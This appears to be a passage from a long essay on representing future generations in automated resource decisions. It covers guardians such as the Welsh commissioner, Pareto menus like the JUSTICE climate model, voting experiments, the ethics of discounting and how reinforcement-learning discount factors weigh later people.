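### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a commissioner to advise and monitor them. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for a single seven-year term. The commissioner can review how a public body works and make recommendations. The body must follow them or publicly explain why it will not.

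Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, reports that the office has 28 staff. Each year, the government, the Welsh parliament and the Auditor General must approve its budget of between 1 and 2 million pounds.

The best-known test was a plan for a motorway around Newport, which would have cost more than a billion pounds and crossed protected wetlands. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although a planning inspector had recommended it. Drakeford said he would have refused it on cost alone, but also on environmental damage alone. Howe's opposition probably made it easier for him to give the environmental reason, but it is hard to show that it changed the result.

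The Welsh commissioner cannot block a decision, which may be one reason the office still exists. Rose compared eight independent guardians of future generations and scored their formal powers out of 21. The Welsh commissioner scored 12. Hungary's ombudsman, who could go to court, scored 19, and Israel's commissioner, who could delay legislation, scored 15. Those two offices no longer exist, though Hungary replaced its ombudsman with a weaker deputy commissioner, who scored 13.

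Weak guardians can also be short-lived. A French council that scored 6 lasted only from 1993 to 1995. Rose concludes that guardians last longest when they are neither too strong nor too weak, though eight cases are too few to be confident of this. The Israeli example is still a useful warning. After disputes over the commissioner's budget and influence, the Knesset did not fill the post again.

### Can a stand-in be legitimate?

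Voters choose ordinary representatives and can dismiss them. Future people can do neither, and Ekeli accepts that no design will change this. One reply is that babies don't choose their guardians either, and nobody thinks they would be better off without them. But children can complain about a bad guardian once they grow up, while people born in 2150 will never meet the guardians appointed for them today.

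The philosopher Tyler John proposes an assembly of randomly selected citizens who would later receive rewards according to how well future generations fare. This would give members a reason to care about what happens after they leave. However, they would have to live long enough to collect, so the rewards would probably work better for the next thirty years than for the next three hundred. A later government would also have to provide the promised rewards.

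The objection is stronger against some powers than others. An office needs little authority to ask questions and demand reasons, but it would need much more to block a dam permanently, and none of the main proposals for parliaments gives a stand-in that power.

Appointees may also use the future as cover for present interests. An irrigation company could always say that future farmers need its canal. Dobson conceded that a vote for future generations would largely be a vote for the politics that environmentalists already want. Tine Stein, a German political scientist, proposed a separate ecological council that could delay laws. Parliament would elect its members for a single nine-year term, so that they need not worry about popularity. Ekeli replies that the parties would fill the council with their own supporters, and would try harder to do so the more power it had.

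Long single terms at least remove the need to please whoever decides on reappointment. Splitting the nominations, as on the Whanganui, makes it harder for one side to control the office. Public debate may also help, because people who must give public-spirited reasons sometimes drop proposals they cannot defend in those terms. The political theorist Jon Elster has described this effect as the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". If the irrigation company appeals to future farmers, others can ask what its canal will do to those farmers' soil.

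Another problem with reserved seats is that they make some votes count for more. Suppose a country has a million voters and 100 seats, and reserves five seats for the 20,000 members of environmental groups. If the members also vote in the ordinary election, they get two votes each. Dobson suggested that they could give up their ordinary vote, but they would still have one seat for every 4,000 voters, while everyone else would have one for about every 10,300.

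Equal treatment would give the 20,000 members two seats, which they could win anyway under proportional representation. Dobson's suggestion therefore either leaves votes unequal or does very little for future people. Ekeli once proposed giving every voter a second vote for the reserved seats. That keeps votes equal, but relies on the same voters to be less short-sighted with their second vote. The power to delay avoids the problem more simply, since all members of parliament win their seats in the usual way and a majority still makes the final decision.

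### Where a stand-in could enter an automated system

Nobody designed these offices with software in mind, but a dam operator could adapt their powers:

| Point of entry | What the stand-in could do at a dam | Similar power elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing objectives | Ask for a floodplain objective, or a value for water left at the end of the run | Welsh commissioner's advice to public bodies |
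| Setting limits | Propose a minimum flow | Israeli commissioner's right to initiate bills |
| Vetoing a policy | Delay its adoption and demand changes | Israeli commissioner's power to delay laws |
| Triggering review | Make the operator respond when fish numbers fall | Welsh bodies' duty to follow a recommendation or explain why not |

How early the stand-in gets involved matters a great deal. If the optimiser has already discarded every policy that keeps an unlisted floodplain wet, a stand-in who first sees the results at the veto stage can keep rejecting policies without finding one that protects it. The stand-in would need a say in the objectives, or at least the right to have the search run again with a new objective.

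Existing stand-ins have the least influence around the time a decision is made. Rose identified 25 of them in democracies worldwide. All could help set the agenda, but fewer than half took part in drafting policy, and only Israel's commissioner had a role in adopting it.

A veto is also more complicated at a dam than in a parliament. Delaying a bill leaves the old law in force, but a reservoir keeps filling during a dispute, and keeping the gates shut is also a decision about who gets water. The operator therefore has to agree in advance how the dam will be run during a delay. Continuing with the last approved policy is an obvious choice, unless that policy is drying out the floodplain.

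A person also can't check every decision. California's grid software processes a night's outage requests in minutes, so a stand-in there could examine only the rules behind the recommendations and a sample of the results. At a dam, the stand-in could approve the policy and agree on events that would trigger a new review, such as two months below the minimum flow in one year. Retraining the software should also trigger a review, because the new policy may behave differently from the approved one.

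Ekeli's rule about the burden of proof would be useful here. A stand-in with a small staff cannot match the operator's engineers, but it might be able to run one simulation that shows serious harm to the fishery. The operator, who has the full model and the data, would then have to show that the harm is unlikely. The stand-in would need access to the simulator for this to work. The Whanganui guardians can already ask government departments for technical advice, which the departments must give where practicable, but that duty does not cover a power company's software.

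## Fifth view: show the trade-offs and let people choose

A stand-in can argue for the fish below a dam, but somebody still has to decide how much the fish matter compared with the harvest. On the fifth view, which is common among people who build models with several objectives, the software should never make that decision. It should work out what is possible and what each option would sacrifice, and then people who answer to the public should choose. The researchers who built the Nile benchmark followed this approach, producing a Pareto front without recommending a policy from it.

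### Why the software should not do the weighing

Suppose a dam operator cuts a district's irrigation water to protect a fishery. If a minister made that choice, the farmers can demand reasons and vote for somebody else, but if an engineer made it two years earlier by setting a weight to 0.3, they may not even know that anyone chose. People have more reason to accept a decision they dislike when they can question and replace whoever made it. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly when it told parliament to settle the later emissions allowances through legislation, where the public could debate them.

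People also disagree about which rule is right, and better arithmetic will not settle that disagreement. In the earlier example of three plans for a valley, each plan came first under a different rule. Software built on any one of these rules would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Offering several plans requires less agreement, because people can support the same plan for different reasons, as economists and philosophers did when they supported a 2 per cent discount rate.

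Values also change over time. Engineers automating a dam in 1955 would probably have seen a wetland as land to be drained, and a controller that kept their weights would still be draining it. If people choose again every few years, later generations can apply their own values. But changing the weights can't reverse permanent losses, such as the extinction of a species.

Showing the trade-offs also has a practical advantage, because people often can't say what weight they want until they see the results. Suppose policy A earns farmers 50 million dollars a year and keeps 20 per cent of the fish, B earns 45 million and keeps 60 per cent, and C earns 30 million and keeps 70 per cent. Moving from A to B costs 125,000 dollars a year for each extra percentage point of fish, while moving from B to C costs 1.5 million. Many people would pay the lower price and refuse the higher one, but someone who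 had to set a weight in advance would have to do so without knowing either price.

### JUSTICE: 12 regions and 285 years

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to climate policy. Its system, JUSTICE, is an integrated assessment model, a joint model of the economy and the climate used to compare emissions paths. Most such models maximise a single objective, which Biswas and colleagues consider ethically problematic because it favours powerful groups and neglects things like biodiversity and deaths.

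JUSTICE divides the world into 12 regions and gives each one a learning agent. Every year from 2015, each agent decides what share of its region's emissions to cut and what share of its output to invest, both in steps of 10 percentage points. The model then calculates:

net output = gross output − climate damage − cost of cutting emissions

FAIR, a program that quickly approximates much larger climate models, calculates the global temperature from the regions' combined emissions. That temperature determines the damage in each region. The run continues to 2300 because the climate responds slowly to emissions.

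Each year's reward has two parts:

- 1 divided by the rise in global temperature since pre-industrial times, in °C
- the world's total net output

Biswas and colleagues trained a team of agents for each of 100 weightings of these two rewards, and repeated the process with ten random seeds. After they discarded every policy that another one dominated, 22 were left. As Rawat points out, these only approximate the true front, so the search may have missed other efficient policies.

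The researchers then highlighted three of the 22 policies. Their economic policy produces the most output and the most warming. They chose their climate policy because it allows only slightly more warming than the coolest of the 22 and produces much more output, like policy B at the dam. The compromise policy lies between the two.

### The comparison with RICE50+

JUSTICE takes its economics from RICE50+, a model with 57 regions that maximises one welfare function and returns one policy. That policy falls near the middle of the JUSTICE front, and the compromise policy does slightly better on both temperature and output. The compromise policy produces a little less output than the RICE50+ policy in the near term but later produces hundreds of trillions of dollars more, because early emissions cuts reduce climate damage. All three highlighted policies cut emissions quickly, whereas the effort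 to cut emissions in RICE50+ peaks only around 2150.

The compromise policy's better temperature result is weaker evidence than it seems. Under that policy, warming reaches about 3.5°C by 2300, well above what RICE50+ projects for its own policy. The compromise can still score better because the comparison uses the average temperature over the whole run. Biswas and colleagues attribute the gap to RICE50+'s simpler climate model, which they think underestimates warming. If they are right, the two policies were tested under different climates, and a fair test would run both through FAIR.

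The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the 12 regions share emissions. Under RICE50+, the coefficient rises to about 0.5 by 2100. The compromise policy has the lowest average inequality of the four. Emissions are shared less evenly under the climate policy, possibly because it makes developing countries limit their emissions while they still need to grow. They are also shared less evenly under the economic policy, probably because rich regions that already emit a lot emit even more.

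The index measures a narrow kind of equality. It counts each region once, whatever its population, and doesn't show who suffers the damage or pays for the cuts. Biswas and colleagues accept that designing a fair policy would require separate equity objectives that cover these things, as well as smaller regions.

They list several other limits. All the agents receive the same global reward, so each would accept a loss at home in return for a larger gain elsewhere, which real governments rarely do. The method uses weighted sums, which can miss some compromises, like the (4, 4) option in the earlier example. The model assumes that drastic emissions cuts began in 2015. Biswas and colleagues call cuts on that scale infeasible, and since 2015 has passed, nobody can now choose any of the 22 paths exactly as calculated. They present the paths as a basis for discussion, and have not yet tested with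 climate negotiators which parts of the system would help.

### Who writes the menu

The designers do some of the weighing before anyone sees the options, though supporters of this view want people to do it. The JUSTICE team calculated inequality only after the search, so the program could have discarded a far more equal policy before anyone saw it, as with the unlisted floodplain on the Nile.

The formula for the temperature reward also contains a judgement, because it gives less weight to warming at higher temperatures. A rise from 1 to 1.5°C lowers the reward by 0.33, but a rise from 3 to 3.5°C lowers it by only 0.05, although the later rise would probably do more harm. The model separately counts the damage warming does to output, but that doesn't correct the temperature reward. Rawat describes this reward as the negative of the temperature, which would make the two rises count equally.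 Few people looking at a chart of 22 policies would realise that the formula helped determine which ones appeared.

The menu leaves out some questions. The 100 settings changed only the balance between temperature and output, so nobody could use them to choose how much people in 2200 should count compared with people in 2030. The options on the menu also depend on the search algorithm, as the Nile benchmark showed. Somebody also has to shorten a long menu, since no parliament will compare the 845 Nile policies that EMODPS returned.

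People who vote on a menu still need a rule for combining their votes. This is fairly easy with two objectives, because the policies lie along a line from the coolest to the richest. If all voters like a policy less the further it is from their favourite, the median voter's favourite beats any other in a majority vote. Against a cooler policy, for example, it wins the votes of the median voter and everyone whose favourite is richer. With three objectives the policies no longer lie along a line, and majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did with plans X, Y and Z.

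A supporter can reply that people can inspect a menu and ask for another one, which they can't do with a single answer. But this helps only people who know what is missing and can get the search run again.

### Decisions that cannot wait for a vote

The Nile simulation involves 960 releases over twenty years, and a power grid has to respond within seconds when a large plant fails. People therefore have to choose a policy in advance and let the software apply it. That policy settles trade-offs in situations they may never have imagined, such as a third dry year in a row.

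Because averages can hide bad years, the menu should also show how each policy performs in the worst droughts. The people choosing can also set some priorities themselves, such as deciding that hospitals should be the last to lose power in a shortage. A public body can spend months debating the order of priority, and the software can then apply it within seconds when a shortage occurs.

### An experiment with a common pool

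The people who choose from the menu are all alive now, and they might choose what suits themselves. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a game. A group of five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow. Only strangers in later groups benefited from what a group left behind.

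When people decided individually, 68 per cent took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but most pools still collapsed. Only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second group had been refilled. Two refilled pools were left for the third group and none for the fourth.

In another 20 games, each member proposed an amount and everybody received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived to the end. Voting worked less well when the limit was stricter, and each 10-unit reduction in the limit lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Even then, voting did much better than individual choice had done with the easier limit.

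A simplified calculation shows why voting had such a large effect. Suppose cooperators always take 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five members cooperate. If each person has a 68 per cent chance of cooperating, the pool has about a 15 per cent chance of surviving. With a median vote, three cooperators are enough, and the chance rises to 81 per cent. Voting also raised the share of cooperators in the experiment to 88 per cent, which would make the chance about 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues think more people cooperated because voting reassures those who are willing to hold back only if others do too.

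Far fewer pools survived when the vote bound only three of the five members and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on participants' decisions, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations with full voting, but only 1.5 per cent did with partial voting. This is a problem for rivers and emissions, because a vote in Egypt, for example, doesn't bind Ethiopia.

### Later replications

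*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 prominent experiments, and the voting result was one of only 13 that held up. With 22 new groups, the effect was about as large as in the original (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.82). The replication tested only the first generation's decisions, so it did not check whether pools would last.

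Real limits are also less certain than the game's, since nobody knows exactly how much fishing will make a fish population collapse. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, set the limit at 40 units and told some groups only that it lay between 30 and 50.

| What groups knew about the limit | Pools refilled without voting | Pools refilled with voting |
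|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 units | 16.7% | 87.5% |
| Between 30 and 50 units | 23.1% | 84.6% |

They also simulated applying the median rule to the choices people made without voting. When people knew the limit, the rule raised the share of refilled pools from 19 to 33 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in simulations of real voting, so most of the improvement came from people choosing differently when they voted. When the limit was uncertain, the rule alone raised the share from 8 to 56 per cent, and real voting raised it to 78.

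The 2014 experimenters, in a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, left open whether voting makes people feel more responsible for the future or gives confidence to those who already do. Balmford and colleagues found that people's choices followed their guesses about what others would do, which fits the second explanation better.

Holding back cost participants little money in these games. In the 2023 version each unit was worth 5 cents, so someone who took a fair share of 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents. Participants also voted directly on the amount, while most real decisions go through politicians. Balmford and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups cooperated less when elected representatives decided for them.

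### When the majority wants more

Voting can't protect later people if most voters don't want to protect them. In *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, Katsuki and Hizen (2020) used a game in which groups of three took turns choosing between two options. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger amount, both options became worth 900 yen less for every later group. With six groups, the first could gain 900 yen at a total cost of 4,500 yen to the other five.

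Katsuki and Hizen also tried giving one member, or all three, an extra vote to cast on behalf of later groups. Only about half of these extra votes went to the sustainable option. Koirala, Timilsina and Kotani used a similar game to test whether discussion would help (*Deliberative forms of democracy and intergenerational sustainability dilemma*, 2021). Some groups talked for up to ten minutes before voting, and others also had to leave reasons and advice for the groups that followed.

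| Study | How groups decided | Sustainable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Katsuki and Hizen | One vote each | 9% |
| Katsuki and Hizen | Extra vote for one member | 15% |
| Katsuki and Hizen | Extra vote for every member | 17% |
| Koirala and colleagues | Vote without discussion | 6% (2 of 35) |
| Koirala and colleagues | Discussion, then vote | 12% (4 of 33) |
| Koirala and colleagues | Discussion and reasons for later groups, then vote | 28% (10 of 36) |

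Katsuki and Hizen's percentages come from simulations that regrouped the participants' actual votes. In Koirala and colleagues' study, discussion alone made too little difference for a simple statistical test to rule out chance, but discussion combined with leaving reasons had a clear effect. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the groups that did both took the larger amount.

Katsuki and Hizen attribute the contrast with the 2014 result to the design of the games. In the 2014 common-pool game, taking too much destroyed everything, and most people wanted to avoid that. In Katsuki and Hizen's game, each group left the next one a little worse off, and most people accepted this. A fishery close to collapse resembles the first game, but running down a reservoir or emitting another year's carbon is usually more like the second, because no single decision appears to ruin the future.

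How a menu presents the options may affect what people choose. *When money is not enough* (Testori, 2026) reports two experiments with more than 2,200 participants who shared a resource. Knowing that their decisions would affect a future generation made sustainable outcomes more likely, moderate payments alone did not, and combining the two worked best. A menu of dam policies could similarly remind people of future generations by showing how much water and how many fish each policy would leave in 2060, next to this year's harvest and power.

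## Does a claim weaken because its holder lives later?

People who know how much water a policy would leave in 2060 still have to decide how much it matters. Part of the answer depends on facts, such as how rich people will be by then. The disputed part is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern point out in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018) that at a pure rate of 2 per cent a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts half as much as an identical life that begins today.

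### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that the period in which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view". In 1928 Frank Ramsey, whose rule economists still use to set discount rates, called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones, and blamed the practice on a weak imagination.

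The way many people discount their own futures is a poor guide to weighing the claims of people who live later. Someone who spends too much at 30 and is poor at 80 has mainly harmed themselves, whereas an operator who drains a reservoir takes the water from other people. Chichilnisky and colleagues regard discounting between generations as discrimination by date of birth.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against discounting future harms in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981). At a rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than 16,000 deaths in 200 years. Parfit accepted that distance in time roughly correlates with things that do matter, but thought the correlation too rough to justify a discount rate. For example, later effects are often harder to predict, but we can forecast the radioactivity of buried waste in 2300 better than next summer's rainfall.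 Discounting each forecast for its own uncertainty would be more accurate.

### The case for it

Some defend discounting future people's welfare on democratic grounds. If most voters care less about the distant future, a government that cares more is arguably overruling them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit replied that this argument concerns what a government may do against its citizens' wishes, not whether those wishes are right. A dam operator may have to follow the vote, but the voters still have to decide how much people in 2150 should count. None of the people whose welfare would be discounted can take part in that vote.

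A better defence starts from special obligations. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and a generation might similarly owe more to its children than to remote descendants. Stern, who otherwise opposes pure time preference, called this the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction", as Mogensen notes in a talk, *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*

Parfit had two objections. The first is that special ties might justify giving later people somewhat less weight, but not a weight that keeps falling towards zero. The second is that special ties do not excuse serious harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens' health than on foreigners', but it may not move a dangerous weapons test abroad to spare its citizens. Mogensen's paper of the same title answers these objections and then raises other limits of the argument, though these limits largely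 disappear when a decision concerns the whole world.

Even if Mogensen is right, a fixed yearly discount seems hard to defend on grounds of kinship. At 2 per cent, a person born in 500 years counts for about a twenty-thousandth as much as a person born now. We may owe our children more than strangers, but we surely don't owe a living stranger 20,000 times as much as our own descendants. A weight based on kinship should therefore level off. Such a weight also suits a global emissions budget better than the Nile, where an Ethiopian operator who favoured kin would have to give less weight to living Egyptians too.

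Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* defends having less concern for people who live later on wider grounds, including equality and the chance that future people will never exist. That chance is a reason to use probabilities, which can rise as well as fall when the evidence changes.

### How much a zero rate would ask of us

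The economist Kenneth Arrow was more worried about sacrifice. Suppose one generation can give up a bag of grain to provide a hundredth of a bag every year forever. Without discounting, the endless gains outweigh the loss. The same is true of each further bag, until the generation has almost nothing left to eat.

We can see how large the effect might be with a simple economy in which capital earns a return r and people save a fraction s of their income. Consumption grows at g = rs. Putting this into the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, gives:

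s = (r − δ) ÷ (ηr)

Here δ is pure time preference and η, as before, measures how quickly extra money loses value. With a return of 4 per cent, the best saving rates are:

| Pure time preference (δ) | η = 1.25 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 1.5% | 50% | 31% |

Saving 80 per cent of income is clearly too much to ask. But raising η, which measures how much the planner cares about inequality, from 1.25 to 2 reduces saving by exactly as much as adding 1.5 per cent of pure time preference, and is better justified. The people saving are poorer than those who will benefit, so a planner who cares more about inequality will ask less of them. The model also leaves out technical progress, which would make later people richer without any saving.

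Parfit replied that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, whoever benefits. An allocation system can apply this by guaranteeing today's farmers a minimum supply and giving future people's welfare full weight when it allocates the rest. Discounting is a clumsy way to protect people alive today, because it also gives less weight to later harms that they could prevent with very little sacrifice.

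### Growth and extinction

Some good reasons for discounting have nothing to do with time itself. For example, the growth term in the Ramsey rule depends on how rich later people turn out to be. Tarsney (2017) argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that a discount rate is at best a poor substitute for examining growth and uncertainty directly.

Another reason to give later people less weight is that humanity may die out. Chichilnisky and colleagues defend an extinction discounting rule, which multiplies each future generation's welfare by the probability that it will exist. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the figure in the Stern review, people living in a century get a weight of about 90 per cent. If Nordhaus's rate of 1.5 per cent a year were a risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 22 per cent chance of lasting that long.

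The rule gives equal weight to everyone who comes to exist, so a larger generation counts for more. It also avoids the problem of comparing endless streams of welfare if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and no life can be infinitely good or bad.

A designer should be careful about which risks to include in the discount rate. The chance that humans die out is no reason to discount fish, which may outlive us. If the operator's decisions endanger the fish, discounting for that risk would be perverse, because the fish would count for less the more the operator endangered them. The same applies to humanity if a policy changes its chance of survival. A fixed discount rate cannot represent a risk that depends on the decision-maker's choices, so the designer has to model that risk separately.

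### Declining rates and broken plans

Uncertainty about a risk makes the appropriate rate decline. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive this for several kinds of hazard. Suppose the best estimate of the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but the true figure could be much lower or higher. For one common way of describing that spread, the weight after t years is:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.01t)

This gives 50 per cent after 100 years and 25 per cent after 300. A known risk of 1 per cent would give about 37 and 5 per cent. The figures differ because the dangerous possibilities have mostly ended in disaster by then, so nearly all the people still alive are in the safer ones.

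However, declining rates can make planners break their own plans. Suppose the rate is 3 per cent for the next 30 years and 2.5 per cent after that. An operator planning today would agree to give up a million dollars of crops in 2060 for 1.027 million in 2061, because the rate between those years is 2.5 per cent. But if the operator of 2060 restarts the schedule, the rate is 3 per cent, so the deal no longer looks worthwhile and the operator sends the water saved for 2061 to the fields a year early.

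*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) cites a 1955 proof that a schedule which restarts every year avoids such reversals only if the rate is constant. A schedule tied to calendar dates also avoids them. So does one based on an uncertain risk, as long as the planners keep updating their estimate of that risk. In the example, a century without disaster should lower the estimate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the same figure the original plan used for that date.

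*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which extends reinforcement learning to other forms of discounting, notes that the best policy under them may have to change over time. A dam controller with a declining discount rate would need the year as an input. The Nile controller's only inputs are the month and the four reservoir levels, so it would make the same decision in 2026 and 2044 if those inputs were the same.

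### People who would not otherwise exist

Parfit also raised a problem that remains even if living later doesn't weaken a claim. Suppose the people of a valley can use up their groundwater over the next century or conserve it. Using it up brings new farms and towns, so people move, meet different partners and have children at different times. A child conceived a month later would be a different child. After 150 years, probably nobody in the valley would have existed under the other policy.

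A woman born there in 2175, after the wells have run dry, might have a life that is hard but worth living. If her ancestors had conserved the water, she would never have been born, so wasting it did not make her worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It threatens the natural explanation of why wasting the water is wrong, which is that it harms the people who come later.

Parfit's own response was to compare outcomes without regard to who is in them. If a thousand people would live in the valley either way, and their average welfare would be 50 with conservation and 30 without it, conserving is better even though the people would be different. An allocation system can easily use this approach because most welfare formulas already include "residents in 2175" without identifying individuals.

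The choice becomes harder when the policy also changes how many people there are. Suppose using up the water leads to 2,000 residents with an average welfare of 30, while conserving it leads to 1,000 with an average of 50. Using up the water gives the higher total, 60,000 against 50,000, but conserving it gives the higher average. The designer has to choose one of these measures or find another rule, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

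An outcome can also be better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. *Staking our future* (Mogensen, 2019) discusses whether people have a duty to delay conceiving a child if waiting would lead to a better life for a different child. Perhaps they don't, but a water authority seems less able to rely on that answer, because its job is to look after a valley and it has no comparable private freedom to protect.

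Another reply defines harm by a threshold. The woman has a complaint if the policy leaves her without enough water to live decently, whatever would have happened otherwise. Meyer and Roser defend this sufficiency view. A designer can turn it into a limit, but it gives no reason to leave her more than enough.

Some philosophers instead think the wrong lies in the decision-makers' attitude, such as indifference to whoever comes next. A public inquiry could use that idea, but an optimiser cannot, because it ranks policies and has no access to the motives behind them. Others accept that the policy wrongs nobody who owes their existence to it. On that view, a system could still protect children already alive, but it would give little weight to people born more than a few generations from now, which is hard to accept.

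Comparing outcomes works best as the general rule for allocation, with a threshold to protect against the worst cases. Neither the comparison nor the threshold requires knowing who will be born.

### How a training setting becomes a weight

When engineers choose a discount factor, they often decide without meaning to whether later people's claims count for less. Rawat explains that economists treat this factor as part of people's preferences, while in reinforcement learning it is often a setting that the user tunes.

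Designers have good technical reasons to keep the discount factor below 1. If the reward is never more than 1 a month, a factor of 0.99 caps the total at 100, even over an endless future. A lower factor also speeds up the calculation of long-run values, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most that factor. Halving the error takes up to 69 rounds at 0.99 and 277 at 0.9975, which is the monthly equivalent of a 3 per cent annual discount rate. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that most algorithms of this kind become less stable as the factor approaches 1.

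*Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016) used a discount factor of about 0.9 for a reservoir controller because experiments with that value gave good results. If each time step were a month, water delivered a year later would have only 28 per cent of the weight of water delivered now.

With monthly steps, the common setting of 0.99 is a discount rate of 12.8 per cent a year, since 1 ÷ 0.99¹² = 1.128. The table compares this with other illustrative settings over the 20 years of the Nile simulation and the 285 years of the JUSTICE climate model.

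| Discount factor | Yearly rate | Weight after 20 years | Weight after 285 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per month | 12.8% | 9% | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 per month | 1.2% | 79% | 3% |
| 0.99 per year | 1.0% | 82% | 6% |
| 0.999 per year | 0.1% | 98% | 75% |

A discount factor of 0.99 therefore has very different effects depending on the length of a step. Readers may not learn which value a study used. Osika and colleagues give only the permitted range in their Nile paper and put the tuned settings in an online appendix. Biswas and colleagues include a discount factor in the equations for JUSTICE but do not state its value, although it helps determine how much the climate of 2300 affects the policies the agents learn.

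What the reward measures also matters. If it measures money, part of the discount could reflect growing wealth. But the Nile rewards include unmet demand for water, and a farmer in 2044 needs water for a crop as much as a farmer does today. Discounting future shortfalls in water is hard to distinguish from pure time preference.

The risk that the process will end cannot justify a discount factor of 0.99. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that this factor is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance, at every step, that the process ends. With monthly steps, that would mean a 91 per cent chance that the Nile stops mattering within twenty years, which nobody believes.

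Programmers sometimes discount the past for similar reasons. A system that tries to be fair over time has to remember who has received what, and the totals grow without limit. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, keep them manageable by fading old allocations:

new total = γₚ × old total + latest benefit

If γₚ is 0.9 a year, a shortage that an irrigation district suffered ten years ago counts 35 per cent as much as one today. Kumar and Yeoh point to evidence that people also give less weight to old events when they judge fairness. Perfect memory can also produce odd results. If one person receives everything for ten rounds before a second arrives, a system that remembers every round may give the newcomer nearly everything until their totals are equal. But a district that has gone short for years could reasonably object that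 its claim is fading to make the software easier to train.

### Removing the discount factor

Designers can avoid discounting by maximising the average reward per step over an endless run. This suits a river that will keep flowing, and it gives no period an advantage for coming first. But welfare during any finite period has no effect on the average. A policy that gives every generation a welfare of 10 has the same average as one that gives people nothing for 50 years and 10 forever after. If the second policy eventually gave 10.1 instead, it would score higher, so Arrow's worry about sacrifice applies in an extreme form.

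A discount factor close enough to 1 also leads to a policy with the best long-run average, according to *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025). But it is hard to know how close is enough, because that depends on how the river behaves, which the algorithm is still learning.

Alternatively, designers can set an end date and add up rewards without discounting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that a fixed horizon keeps the total finite and avoids a bias towards short-term rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material* (2014) used a discount factor of 1 over 100 steps in an early reservoir benchmark. This method gives equal weight to everyone within the period and none to people who live after it.

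The date at which an AI stops counting benefits can matter more than the discount rate it uses. If a river provides the same benefits every year forever, about 55 per cent of their present value at a 3 per cent discount rate comes after the first twenty years. An AI that counts only those twenty years leaves out more than half of what even a fairly impatient planner would want to protect.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard toolkit for reinforcement learning, separates two reasons for stopping a run. Termination means there is no more reward to gain, while truncation means a time limit cut the run short. A racing agent that treats truncation as termination learns to drive for exactly the number of laps in its training runs. A dam controller that makes the same mistake could learn that water left in the reservoir at the end of a run is worthless.

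*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends adding an estimate of future reward wherever a run stops only because of a time limit. On the Nile, this would give value to the water behind the dams at the end of 2044. The estimate needs a discount factor or some other way to keep an endless total finite, so someone must still choose how much weight to give later people.

Longer simulations help, but discounting can make them seem unnecessary. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) chooses how long to run a simulation by calculating when the remaining discounted reward becomes negligible. This is sensible in a game, but for an AI managing a river, the reward treated as negligible includes the water supply of people who live later.

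*The Battle of the Water Futures* (2025), a planning problem based on Dutch drinking water, sets a more distant end date. Planners must keep a national network running until the end of the century, with fairness across generations as a secondary goal, and they revise the plan every 25 years. Revision lets later people correct mistakes, but if the end date is fixed, a plan written in 2075 covers only 25 years. Setting a later end date at each revision would avoid this.

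### What evidence could settle

Better evidence could narrow many of these disagreements. Economists can improve forecasts of growth, scientists can estimate the risk of disasters, and demographers can project how many people will depend on a river. Modellers can work out how much people today would have to give up under a given discount rate. The designer should update the numbers as these estimates improve.

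Studies of how people choose are of limited use here. Tannira and Bettencourt show that someone who expects a reward to grow slowly behaves just like someone who discounts it quickly, so measured impatience may reflect expectations as well as preferences. Even a perfect measurement would show only how much people care about later welfare, not whether they are right to care that much, whether kinship justifies extra weight, or whether a policy can wrong someone who owes their existence to it.

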